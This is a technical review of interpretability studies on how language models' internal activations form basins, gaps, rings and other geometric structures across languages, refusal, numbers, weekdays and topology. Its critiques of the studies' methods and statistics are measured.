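They also mapped six spheres in OLMo, each passing through three randomly chosen activations. The basins divided the occupied area fairly evenly and lay together in one hemisphere. This grouping probably results from anisotropy, because activations with a large shared component always lie less than 90 degrees apart.

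### Three languages on one map

To look for basins that belong to concepts, the researchers averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer-16 activations over Wikipedia documents in English, Chinese and Greek. They took the contrastive directions from English to Chinese and from English to Greek, made them perpendicular, and used them as the axes of a map. They drew it around six activations, two from each language, and coloured each point by how much layers 16 to 19 expand the surface there.

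Every map had three dark areas of low expansion, one for each language, and each activation lay in the area for its own language. Finlayson and colleagues say that one can tell an activation's language just by looking at its map.

The bright ridges on the map are the barriers, and two languages border each other where a ridge separates their basins. The ridges form a T. English lies on one side of the bar, and Chinese and Greek lie on the other, separated from each other by the stem, so each language borders both of the others. If the model treated the three alike, we would expect the ridges to form a Y, with each language taking 120 degrees at the junction. In the T, English takes 180 degrees and Chinese and Greek take 90 each.

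Finlayson and colleagues see a hint of hierarchy here, with English, the main language of the training data, set apart from the rest. The distances between the languages' average activations might also be enough to explain the shape. Suppose that these averages are at (0, 0) for English, (10, 1) for Chinese and (10, −1) for Greek, and that each point belongs to the language with the nearest average. English's region then spans about 169 degrees where the three borders meet, and the other two span about 96 degrees each. The borders almost form a T, only because Chinese and Greek are much closer to each other than to English. Drawing these nearest-average borders on the real maps would show whether the barriers follow them.

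Even if they do, the ridges in the maps show where the model's own layers pull activations apart, which a Voronoi diagram does not. The maps are therefore the clearest evidence so far about which concepts share an output boundary.

However, the evidence comes from only one plane, which passes through the averages of three languages the researchers picked. Three Voronoi cells nearly always border one another in such a plane. The average for Spanish or Russian would lie elsewhere, and its basin might be between English and Greek on another route. Finding pairs that don't border each other would require maps with many more languages.

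Finlayson and colleagues also followed the English–Chinese direction with the preceding text removed and recorded the model's top prediction at each angle. The top prediction was an English token in one basin and a Chinese token in the other. It also sometimes changed without a change of script, which fits the idea that a language basin covers more than a single prediction.

### Choosing a steering strength

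If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, it should fail when the step is too short or too long. Finlayson and colleagues turned this prediction into a method that sets the steering strength separately for each token. The step itself stays straight, whereas some other methods steer along curves. The procedure is:

1. Measure the speed along the English–Chinese direction and find the basin that contains the activation.
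2. Move the activation to the lowest speed minimum in the Chinese direction, up to a maximum strength.
3. If there is no such minimum but there is one in the opposite direction, leave the activation alone, since the output is probably Chinese already.
4. If there is no second minimum in either direction, use a fixed strength tuned in advance. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases needed this.

They tested the method on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. One comparison added the contrastive direction at its original length, and another added it at a single strength tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia activations. An "oracle" tried different strengths on each token and kept the one that worked best. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was in the wrong or the right script. The remaining predictions, such as punctuation, belong to no particular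 language.

| Strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, FineWeb | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

The paper's headline figure of a 19 per cent reduction in non-Chinese tokens is relative and applies to FineWeb, where the share fell from 8.18 to 6.61 per cent. On Wikipedia it fell from 11.18 to 10.55 per cent, a relative reduction of about 6 per cent. The adaptive method closed 37 per cent of the gap between tuned steering and the oracle on FineWeb, but only 9 per cent on Wikipedia.

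The differences are statistically significant. The larger gain on FineWeb makes sense, because a strength tuned on Wikipedia may not suit other texts, while the adaptive method measures each new activation. Still, most of the improvement over the original vector came from tuning a single number. The paper's term for the method, "parameter-free", is slightly overstated, since the method has a maximum strength and a tuned fallback.

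The experiment shows that the position of a speed minimum is useful for choosing a strength, but it gives less support to Finlayson and colleagues' conclusion that basins play an active role in the model's computation. The fixed strengths are a weak baseline, since any sensible rule that adapts to each token might beat them. One such rule would move every activation until its projection onto the English–Chinese direction matched the Chinese average. If landing in the basin worked better than this rule, the case for an active role would be much stronger.

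The test also checks only the script of the next token, so a Chinese character that makes no sense in the sentence counts as a success.

### Refusal and compliance

For refusal, the researchers took the contrastive direction between harmful and harmless requests in Llama 3 8B Instruct, measured at the token that ends the user's message. They mapped every token of the model's reply, with the refusal direction as the vertical axis and a random direction as the horizontal axis.

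When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lay in a basin on the compliant side, and many maps showed a second, shallower basin towards refusal. When it replied to "How do I poison someone?", the activations lay in a deep basin on the refusal side, with a shallow one towards compliance.

Finlayson and colleagues then steered only the first token of the reply to the harmless question, moving it to the speed minimum in the refusal basin. The model refused, and the later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin. This single push is less intrusive than the usual method, which applies a weaker push at every token of the request and the reply.

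The later tokens are poor evidence that the basin kept the activations on the refusal side of the barrier. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, its earlier words make further refusal likely, and activations for refusing text would lie on that side anyway. A better test would vary the size of the first push and check whether refusals start when the push is large enough to move the activations across the barrier. These results also come from a few example replies, so they show that such basins can occur but not how reliably a model's behaviour follows them.

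### Layers as contractions

Chytas and Singh (2026) use the language of attractors more literally in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*. They conjecture that a model's layers act like repeated contractions, drawing all prompts about a concept towards an attractor specific to that concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share little wording but have similar activations at layer 24, separate from the activations for prompts about Harry Potter, Narnia and Star Wars.

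To support the conjecture, they fit a single map to each concept,

φ(h) = Mh + t

where M has to be a contraction. They choose M, t and the number of repetitions so that φ carries the concept's activations from layer 0 to roughly where the model puts them at the later layer. But a rough fit of this kind always exists for a tight cluster. Setting M to zero and t to the cluster's average sends every activation to that average in one step. The fit therefore confirms that the prompts cluster, but it can't show that the real layers contract.

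Direct measurements make uniform contraction look unlikely. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) estimates the strongest stretching in each layer of two small Pythia models at several stages of training. Training increased this stretching in every layer, but the directions that successive layers stretch most became less aligned, so the network as a whole stretched small differences only moderately. This is compatible with the basins of Finlayson and colleagues, because a layer can stretch some directions or areas while compressing others. However, the measurements cover only eight prompts and models of 70 and 160 million parameters.

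In their applications, Chytas and Singh define an attractor more simply, as the average activation of a concept's examples at the layer that best separates it from other concepts. That layer was 24 for the fictional worlds, 19 for programming languages and 27 for natural languages. Subtracting the average for toxic text from each token's activation at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score for Llama 2 7B from 71.6 to 37.7, but it also lowered a measure of text quality from 73.2 to 61.3. Adding the average for a programming language made Llama 3.1 8B translate code into that language without being told to. These results are useful, but steering with averages works the same way whether or not the layers contract.

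Chytas and Singh also found that English formed two clusters when the sentences came from two collections in different styles. Finlayson and colleagues made their language maps using only Wikipedia text for all three languages, so English might have more than one basin if the texts were more varied.

### Basins along a generated text

A transformer applies the same network repeatedly when it generates text, once for each token. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looks for basins in this process. Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw, the right answer, and sometimes with Yangon.

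Akarlar patched activations between correct and false completions of the same prompt at the first step after they diverged. Inserting an activation from a false completion into a correct one made the result false in up to 87.5 per cent of trials. The reverse patch corrected a false completion in at most 33.3 per cent. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5 and 16.0 per cent. Akarlar concludes that false answers lie in a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

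The peak figures are unreliable because each rests on 24 trials and is the highest of 28 layers. When Akarlar tested layer 20 at the same step more than once, the corruption rate was 87.5 per cent in one experiment and 58.3 in another, and the correction rate ranged from 12.5 to 29.2 per cent. This variation undermines the claim that correction needs sustained patching, since patching four steps in a row succeeded in 33.3 per cent of trials, only slightly above the top of that range.

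The difference between the averages is too large to explain in this way, but the controls show only that unrelated patches rarely correct a false answer. They don't show how often an unrelated patch, or no patch at all, would turn a correct answer into a false one. Many disturbances might make a small model's correct answer false, while few would correct a false one, and this would produce the same asymmetry without a basin. Changing one activation also doesn't erase words the model has already begun to write, such as "Yangon".

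Akarlar's basins exist over successive tokens, while those of Finlayson and colleagues exist over successive layers at one token, so evidence for one kind is little evidence for the other. An exploratory forum post on Gemma 3 27B illustrates the difference by describing basins in the model's activations but denying that they attract anything. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so its numbers should be treated with extra caution.

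The post groups 207 prompts into five clusters by their activations at layer 40 and reports empty gaps between different types of response, such as factual completions and stories. It links each activation to its eight nearest neighbours and compares the shortest path through these links with the straight-line distance. The path was exactly as long as the straight line for two pairs of prompts from the same cluster, and between 2.7 and 3 times as long for three pairs from different clusters.

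A ratio of 1 means the two activations are direct neighbours. When most distances in a high-dimensional space are similar, a path with three links has a ratio near 3 whether or not there is an unusual gap in between. With 207 points in 5,376 dimensions, the space between any two of them is almost certainly empty.

The post also blends pairs of activations at layer 40 and lets the model continue the text. For "The capital of France is", the continuation switched abruptly from a list of capitals to sentences about French landmarks. But generated text can only change in jumps because it consists of whole tokens, and one of the two pairs from the same cluster also produced a jump.

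The post tests for attraction by generating 40 tokens from blends near these switches and tracking the layer-40 activation at each token. The activations didn't move towards any cluster's centre. This is evidence against attraction over successive tokens, but not against compression by later layers, since each new token begins with its own embedding. A test for compression would follow the blends through layers 41 to 62 and check whether those on the same side of a switch move closer together relative to those on the other side.

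## Concepts that shade into one another

A barrier between English and Chinese is plausible because most sentences are clearly in one language or the other. Many other concepts have no natural break. Warm shades into hot, small numbers grow into large ones, and late Monday runs into early Tuesday. A model's activations for such concepts could change just as gradually, or they could form groups with gaps between them.

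### Categorical perception

Psychologists have asked a similar question about people since the 1950s, starting with speech sounds. "Ba" and "pa" differ mainly in how soon the voice starts after the lips open. If an experimenter lengthens this delay in equal steps, listeners hear "ba" up to a certain point and "pa" from then on. Two sounds one step apart seem more different if they lie on opposite sides of that point than if listeners hear both as "ba". This effect is called categorical perception.

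Categorical perception has two main explanations. Learning the categories may stretch people's perception around the dividing line, or the signal itself may contain a jump that affects perception whether or not people know the categories. These explanations are hard to separate in humans, but in a language model researchers can inspect both the input and the distances between its internal representations. Cacioli (2026) did this for numbers in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*.

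### Numbers around 10 and 100

Cacioli tested five instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 3.5 mini) and the base version of Llama 3 8B. The main stimuli were the whole numbers from 4 to 20, in short sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". At each layer, Cacioli averaged each number's activations over four sentences and calculated the cosine distance between every pair of averages.

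The next step was to compare these 136 distances with two templates. The continuous template is the difference between the logarithms of the numbers:

d(x, y) = |ln x − ln y|

The additive template is the same, except that it adds 1 when one number is below 10 and the other is not. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models place consecutive numbers closer together as the numbers grow, which makes logarithms a sensible baseline. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a companion to Cacioli's study, log-magnitude explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in distances, and the number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent.

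The logarithms of 9 and 10 differ by 0.105, so the continuous template puts these numbers 0.105 apart and the additive template puts them 1.105 apart. Both templates give a distance of 0.118 between 8 and 9. So 9 is slightly closer to 10 than to 8 in the continuous template, but in the additive template it is more than nine times as far from 10 as from 8.

The largest distance between two numbers on the same side of the boundary is 0.811, for 4 and 9, so by adding 1 the additive template puts every pair that straddles the boundary farther apart than every pair that doesn't. Cacioli scored the templates by Spearman correlation, so adding 100 instead of 1 would have given the same ranks and the same scores.

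The additive template fitted better than the continuous one in all six models, at every layer the study treats as primary. The same was true for 13 numbers from 70 to 130, with the boundary at 100. The table gives the additive template's average advantage in correlation, which is negative where the continuous template fitted better.

| Model | At 10 | At 100 | At 150 (control) | Hot/cold | Invented words in order |
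|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +0.023 | +0.319 | +0.017 | −0.062 | +0.012 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.060 | +0.268 | +0.042 | −0.038 | +0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.063 | +0.279 | +0.016 | −0.027 | +0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.035 | +0.162 | +0.012 | −0.009 | +0.017 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | +0.087 | +0.476 | +0.012 | −0.039 | +0.007 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | +0.032 | +0.305 | +0.016 | −0.069 | +0.004 |

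Cacioli calculates that the effect is 3.9 to 12.7 times as large at 100 as at 10. Much of that difference may come from the baseline. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the continuous template reached a correlation of 0.921 at its best layer for numbers around 10, so no template could have improved on it by more than 0.079. Its best correlation for numbers around 100 was only 0.442.

Two other measures are easier to interpret. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between consecutive numbers, while steps around 15 were of ordinary length. After controlling for log distance, whether a pair straddled 10 explained another 5 to 27 per cent of the variance, depending on the model.

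At the control boundary of 15, an arbitrary dividing line among the numbers from 11 to 19, the continuous template did better in every model, as expected. Cacioli had predicted that the additive template would have no advantage at the control boundary of 150, but it had a small one in all six models. Cacioli still counts the prediction as upheld and suggests that the effect at 100 may have affected the control. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the advantage at 150 was 0.017, only slightly less than the 0.023 at 10. The step lengths are therefore better evidence for a gap at 10 than the template scores are. The gap at 100 is large enough that the result at 150 does not cast doubt on it.

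### Written form and meaning

Numerals gain a second digit at 10, but people also treat single-digit and double-digit numbers as categories. To separate form from meaning, Cacioli used temperature, where English distinguishes cold from hot but the numerals don't change form at the boundary. The stimuli were 18 temperatures from −20 to 100°C, divided at about 22°C. The continuous template fitted better in all six models.

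The warping appeared where the written form changes, not where only the meaning changes. A boundary in the activations therefore isn't necessarily a boundary in meaning, and a researcher who finds one should check whether the texts on either side also differ in written form.

The temperature result is weaker evidence than this contrast suggests. The additive template can only detect a gap large enough to reorder most of the distances, so it would miss a slight widening between cold and hot. There may be such a widening, because when Cacioli divided a second set of temperatures at 43°C, where English has no distinction, the additive template did worse there than at 22°C in four of the six models. The main set also includes minus signs and several changes in the number of digits, which could have hidden a small effect at 22°C. Cacioli acknowledges that the line between cold and hot is vague,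 so grammatical number or the distinction between living and non-living things would be a sharper test.

I would also want to see the experiment repeated with number words. "Nine" and "ten" differ by one in value, just as 9 and 10 do, but "ten" has no extra digit. If the gap vanished, the written form of the numerals would be the likely cause.

Cacioli replaced familiar numerals with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". The additive template had practically no advantage at the chosen dividing line when the prompt didn't explain the words' order, and a tiny one when the prompt listed them in order. These templates used differences in position, which run up to 16, so adding 1 changes them far less than it changes log distances. The small figures in the last column are therefore not comparable with those for real numbers.

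It is also unclear which aspect of the written form matters. Four of the models split 10 into more tokens than 9, and 100 into more than 99, while Llama 3 uses a single token for each of these numbers. Cacioli concludes that an extra token amplifies the gap but isn't necessary for it. The extra token is indeed unnecessary, but the claim that it amplifies the gap fits only the results at 10, where the Llama models have the smallest advantages. At 100, their advantages are larger than those of every other model except Phi. The gap was also absent from the earliest layers, where it would be expected if it came straight from the embeddings.

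### What the models do with the gap

When asked whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma switched its answer at exactly 10 and Qwen between 11 and 12, while Llama, Mistral and Phi never switched clearly. Cacioli calls the pattern in those three models structural categorical perception, meaning a gap without explicit knowledge of the categories. But Mistral and Phi may have failed because of the question format rather than a lack of knowledge. Mistral mostly chose by the position of the options, and Phi was at chance even when asked which of two numbers was larger.

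Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen answered at least 99.9 per cent of the comparison questions correctly, which left almost no room for higher accuracy on pairs that straddled the boundary. Under Cacioli's preregistered rules, four hypotheses about accuracy and self-monitoring therefore became untestable. Four others succeeded, and the one that predicted a gap for temperature failed. In place of accuracy, Cacioli used the difference between the two options' logits. In every model except Phi, this difference was larger for pairs that straddled 10, with a small to medium effect.

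To test whether the gap influences these answers in Llama 3 8B Instruct, Cacioli trained a linear probe to separate numbers below 10 from the rest and pushed activations in the direction of the probe's weights. At layer 5, the push raised the difference between the options' logits by 0.62, about 8 per cent of its usual size. At layer 8, it lowered the difference by 0.24. At layer 16, where the gap was prominent, the change was only 0.02, although random pushes of the same length had even less effect. Cacioli infers that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that determine the answers.

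The size of the push could also explain the result, because Cacioli made it proportional to the length of the probe's weight vector. Suppose the two categories lie 2 units apart at one layer and 10 at another. A probe whose score rises from 0 to 1 across the gap needs a weight vector of length 0.5 at the first layer and 0.1 at the second. If the push equals that length, it covers a quarter of the first gap but only a hundredth of the second. The intervention would then be weakest where the gap is widest. Pushing every activation by the same fraction of the gap would avoid this.

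The study measures gaps in the arrangement of activations, which need not coincide with output boundaries. The evidence also comes from a single author, a few dozen numbers and models of at most 9.2 billion parameters. But Cacioli preregistered the main analysis, the gap at 100 is large in every model, and the results are nearly the same with cosine and Euclidean distance. It seems safe to conclude that a gap in the activations can accompany a change in written form. The claim that meaning alone can't produce a gap rests on a single vague distinction.

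### Days on a circle

The days of the week form a cycle, so a model can't arrange them on a line without separating two neighbours. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that models arrange them in a circle instead. They grouped sparse autoencoder directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the seven days in calendar order, and those from another group did the same for the months. The autoencoder uses a whole group of directions for a circle because it is penalised for using many directions at once, which favours a separate direction for each part of the circle over two shared axes.

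To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Both models answered about 60 per cent of them correctly. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the point

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

where k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. At early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

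The intervention shows that later layers use the circle to identify which day the prompt mentions, but not that the model adds days by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) find that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

The circle itself may come from patterns in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the frequency with which two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and proves that word vectors learned from such statistics form a circle. The circle persists even when sentences that mention two months together are removed, because other words also vary with the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding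 Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those that relate musical chords.

### The straight path and the curve

If days lie on a circle, a straight path from one day to another cuts across the circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares this path with one that follows the curve.

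They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and took the last activation at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved activations from one day's average to another's in 50 steps and recorded the probability of each day.

On the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passes through Tuesday and then Wednesday. On a straight path, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of the straight path, words that aren't days sometimes become more probable than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* reports the same contrast between Monday and Friday. The curve passes through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, while the straight path gives a noisy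 mixture that includes words other than days.

Suppose the days lay evenly on a flat circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight path between two days k steps apart would be cos(πk/7) from the centre. This distance is 0.90 for neighbours, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart, so the path from Monday to Thursday would pass close to the empty centre. Its points would still be nearest to Monday first, then Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. If outputs followed the nearest average, the straight path and the curved one would give the same sequence of days. But the real averages don't lie in a flat plane, and a straight path between two of them doesn't include any features specific to the days in between.

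Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs differed from those the model produces without intervention. For days, the total difference was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight path. Results were similar for months, ages and letters of the alphabet, and on average the total was 2.8 times as large along the straight path as along the curve.

The comparison favours the curve in two ways. First, the curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model is expected to output those days there. A zigzag of straight lines from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday would also pass through them, and testing it would show whether the curvature adds anything. Second, steering along the curve changes only the activation's 64 leading principal components, whereas the straight method replaces the whole activation and so discards more information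 from the original prompt.

Wurgaft and colleagues avoided the first problem by searching in the opposite direction. They chose a gradual sequence of output probabilities and, starting from a straight path, looked for activations that would produce it. The resulting path bent towards the curve, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. This supports a close match between the arrangements of activations and outputs, at least four layers before the end.

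### Between Monday and Tuesday

A curve through the averages for the seven days of the week has points between Monday and Tuesday, whether or not those points represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues saw no ordinary activations between neighbouring days, but found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle of days might represent continuous time.

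In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that idea in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the curve in the same way but moved the activation at the day's own token after layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The later activations and outputs changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. When they intervened at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, the change was smooth. The results are compatible because plateaus need several layers to form, and only a few layers remain after layer 28.

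Later activations were more sensitive to movement along the ring between days than at the days themselves, by a factor of 3.7 in Llama, 6.7 in Mistral 7B and only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Across all directions of movement, the difference shrank to 12 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in Mistral, and was close to zero in GPT-2 XL. Inside and outside the ring, the areas of low sensitivity extended along lines from the centre through each day, which are the spokes of the title.

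Gupta and colleagues then looked for texts whose activations fall between the spokes. Clock times shifted an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as small. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the ring, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours. Llama evidently represents the time of day in a different direction.

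Uncertain prompts also left the gaps between spokes mostly empty. As prompts ranged from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to an even split between the two days, activations mostly stayed near one day's spoke, moving towards the centre as the prompt became less certain.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were at first scattered almost as widely as the distance between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven separate clusters. Context mostly moves the whole ring, so a point that seems to lie between Monday and Tuesday on the average ring may lie right on Monday on its own sentence's ring.

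There is good evidence for seven separate states, but they could represent the words rather than the days. After only two layers, the activation at "Monday" probably still reflects mainly the token itself, and the seven day names are discrete tokens. If so, this would be another boundary of form. Testing descriptions such as "the day after Sunday" could help distinguish the two explanations. Gupta and colleagues also point out that days are themselves discrete, so colours or other continuous quantities might behave differently.

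### Borders on a ring

Two values on a ring are neighbours if one of the arcs between them contains no other value. Monday's neighbours are Sunday and Tuesday, and no day is first or last. A single boundary can divide a line into numbers below 10 and numbers from 10 up, but a region on a ring needs two. The weekend has one boundary between Friday and Saturday and another between Sunday and Monday.

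These borders depend on considering only activations on the ring. If each point in a flat circle is assigned to the day with the nearest centre, each day's region is a wedge, and Monday's wedge meets Thursday's only at the middle of the circle. In the full residual stream, Monday and Thursday also share a border, as almost any two concepts do in a space with so many dimensions. That border lies off the ring, where ordinary text produces no activations.

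Goodfire's path from Monday to Friday takes four steps forward, although going back through Sunday and Saturday takes only three. Both routes follow the ring, so the days between Monday and Friday depend on the direction of travel.

A prompt can even make unrelated concepts neighbours. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the 25 squares of a grid, where each inner square has four neighbours. They gave the model a list of 2,048 words produced by wandering from square to square. The model's activations for the nouns came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Steering along one dimension of the sheet moved the output through neighbouring squares in that direction and hardly changed its position in the other.

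## Clusters, holes and hierarchies among concepts

Bending and stretching cannot turn a ring into a grid. A ring can become an ellipse or a tangled loop, but it remains one piece with one hole, and only a cut can turn it into a line. Topology studies the features that survive bending and stretching, including the number of connected pieces in a shape, its loops, and the voids it encloses, such as the space inside a balloon.

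These counts can show features that stay the same however the space is stretched, such as a ring, whereas a word's nearest neighbours may change with the distance measure. But researchers have only a finite set of activations and must infer the pieces and holes from them.

### Growing balls around six points

The usual method is persistent homology, which places a ball of radius r (in a plane, a disc) around every point and increases r from zero. For example, the points might be six evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each 1 unit from its two neighbours and 2 units from the point opposite.

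| Radius of the balls | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and above | 1 | 0 |

At a radius of 0.5, each ball touches both neighbours, so the six pieces merge into one and a loop appears around the uncovered middle. At a radius of 1, the balls reach the centre and fill the hole. If the points were unevenly spaced, the pieces would merge one at a time, and the loop would appear when the widest gap closed.

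The method records the radii at which each feature appears and disappears. A loop that persists over a wide range of radii probably reflects the shape of the data, while one that persists over only a narrow range may be due to chance in the sampling.

To save computation, researchers often join two points when their balls touch and fill in a triangle once it has all three sides. With the six points, this shortcut fills the loop at a radius of 0.87 instead of 1. It also creates a hollow octahedron that lasts until the radius reaches 1, even though a circle encloses no void. Small samples can therefore produce features that the underlying shape doesn't have.

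Flattening can also hide a real hole. If we flatten the circle to a fifth of its height, it still has one hole, but the main loop now lasts only from 0.50 to 0.53. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an analysis of unprocessed activations could easily miss a ring.

### Following loops through the layers

*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) applies a variant of this method to four 32-layer models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each prompt at every layer, using prompts from film reviews, general text, mathematical problems and code, and analysed the prompts in groups of 500.

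Within each layer, they joined every prompt to its four nearest neighbours and filled in any triangles. To match features between adjacent layers, they kept the connections that both layers share. The method is called zigzag persistence because the sequence alternates between a layer and its overlap with the next one. A loop's lifetime is measured in layers rather than radii.

Loops that formed in the early layers mostly disappeared within a few layers. Those that formed in the middle layers lasted longest, which suggests that the prompts had settled into stable positions relative to one another. Fewer new loops formed after that, until the last two or three layers rearranged the prompts again.

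To test whether these phases matter, Gardinazzi and colleagues removed blocks of five adjacent layers and measured the models' accuracy on Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references. Removing early layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. Removing layers after the middle did little harm, and removing the last ones caused another drop. They also used the loops to choose which layers to delete. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral's accuracy fell from 62.4 to 53.2 per cent with this method, and to 38.2 per cent when they used a simpler similarity measure to choose the same number of layers. For Llama 2, the simpler measure gave better accuracy, at 44.0 per cent compared with 37.4 per cent using the loops.

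The loops are therefore useful as a statistic about how quickly prompts change places, but the experiments don't show that individual loops mean anything. Four prompts form a loop if A is joined to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but A is not joined to C, nor B to D. This can easily happen without any cyclic concept behind it.

A smaller experiment by Gardinazzi and colleagues does involve a cyclic concept, the months. They gave Mistral twelve prompts of the form "Four months from [month] is" and joined each prompt's representation to its two nearest neighbours. A loop lasted from layer 5 to layer 14 at the month's own token, and another from layer 21 to layer 32 at "is", where the model produces the answer. This fits the evidence that models arrange months in a circle. However, a graph in which every point has at least two connections always contains a cycle, and any cycle longer than a triangle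 can count as a loop. Running the same analysis on sets of twelve unrelated nouns would show how often loops appear by chance.

### Counting dimensions from neighbour distances

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within it. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even in a space of 4,096 dimensions, because one angle specifies any position on it. A curved sheet has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

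Researchers estimate this number from how quickly neighbours accumulate. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the number within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to rᵈ. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a sheet. Turned round, this gives an estimate of d from the distances to two neighbours:

d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r_k / r_{k/2})

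Here r_k is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and r_{k/2} the distance to the (k/2)-th. If the k-th neighbour is 7 per cent farther away than the (k/2)-th, d is about 10, and if it is only 2 per cent farther, d is about 35. The generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator (GRIDE) applies a more careful version of this calculation to all the points at once.

The choice of k determines the size of the neighbourhood used for the estimate at each point. Even a clear shape may not have a single correct dimension, because the dimension can change with that size. A coiled rope, for example, is three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness and one-dimensional at somewhat larger ones.

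### When the neighbours are the same word

Intrinsic dimension is a popular measure of how complex a model's representations are, but Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) show in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that it can be misleading. They took 10,000 activations for nouns and 10,000 for prepositions from Qwen3-8B, each at the last word of a Wikipedia excerpt. With k = 128, nouns had a clearly higher intrinsic dimension at nearly every layer, which might suggest that nouns have richer meanings.

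But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class, with 400 activations per word and matched frequencies, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

The reversal depends on whether a word's neighbours are other words or the same word in other sentences. With 43 prepositions, each word has about 230 activations, so all 128 neighbours of an "under" can be other instances of "under". With 2,600 nouns, each word has about four activations, so at least 98 per cent of its neighbours have to be other nouns. The original comparison therefore compared how individual prepositions vary across contexts with how different nouns relate to each other. The matched comparison measures variation across contexts for both classes, so it also doesn't show which class has richer relations among its words.

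Osman and colleagues tested this explanation with eleven sets of 10,000 activations, ranging from a single repeated noun to 10,000 different ones. If a set has n nouns, each has m = 10,000/n activations. As long as k is below m, the neighbourhood can stay within one word, which they call the local regime. Once k/2 reaches m, both distances in the estimate have to involve other words, which is the global regime. The change should begin at

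n = 10,000 / k

For k = 128, this is about 78 nouns. The estimates changed where the formula predicts for all six values of k, in all eight models, and with another estimator. Dimension decreased with the number of nouns in the local regime and increased with it, up to a ceiling, in the global regime.

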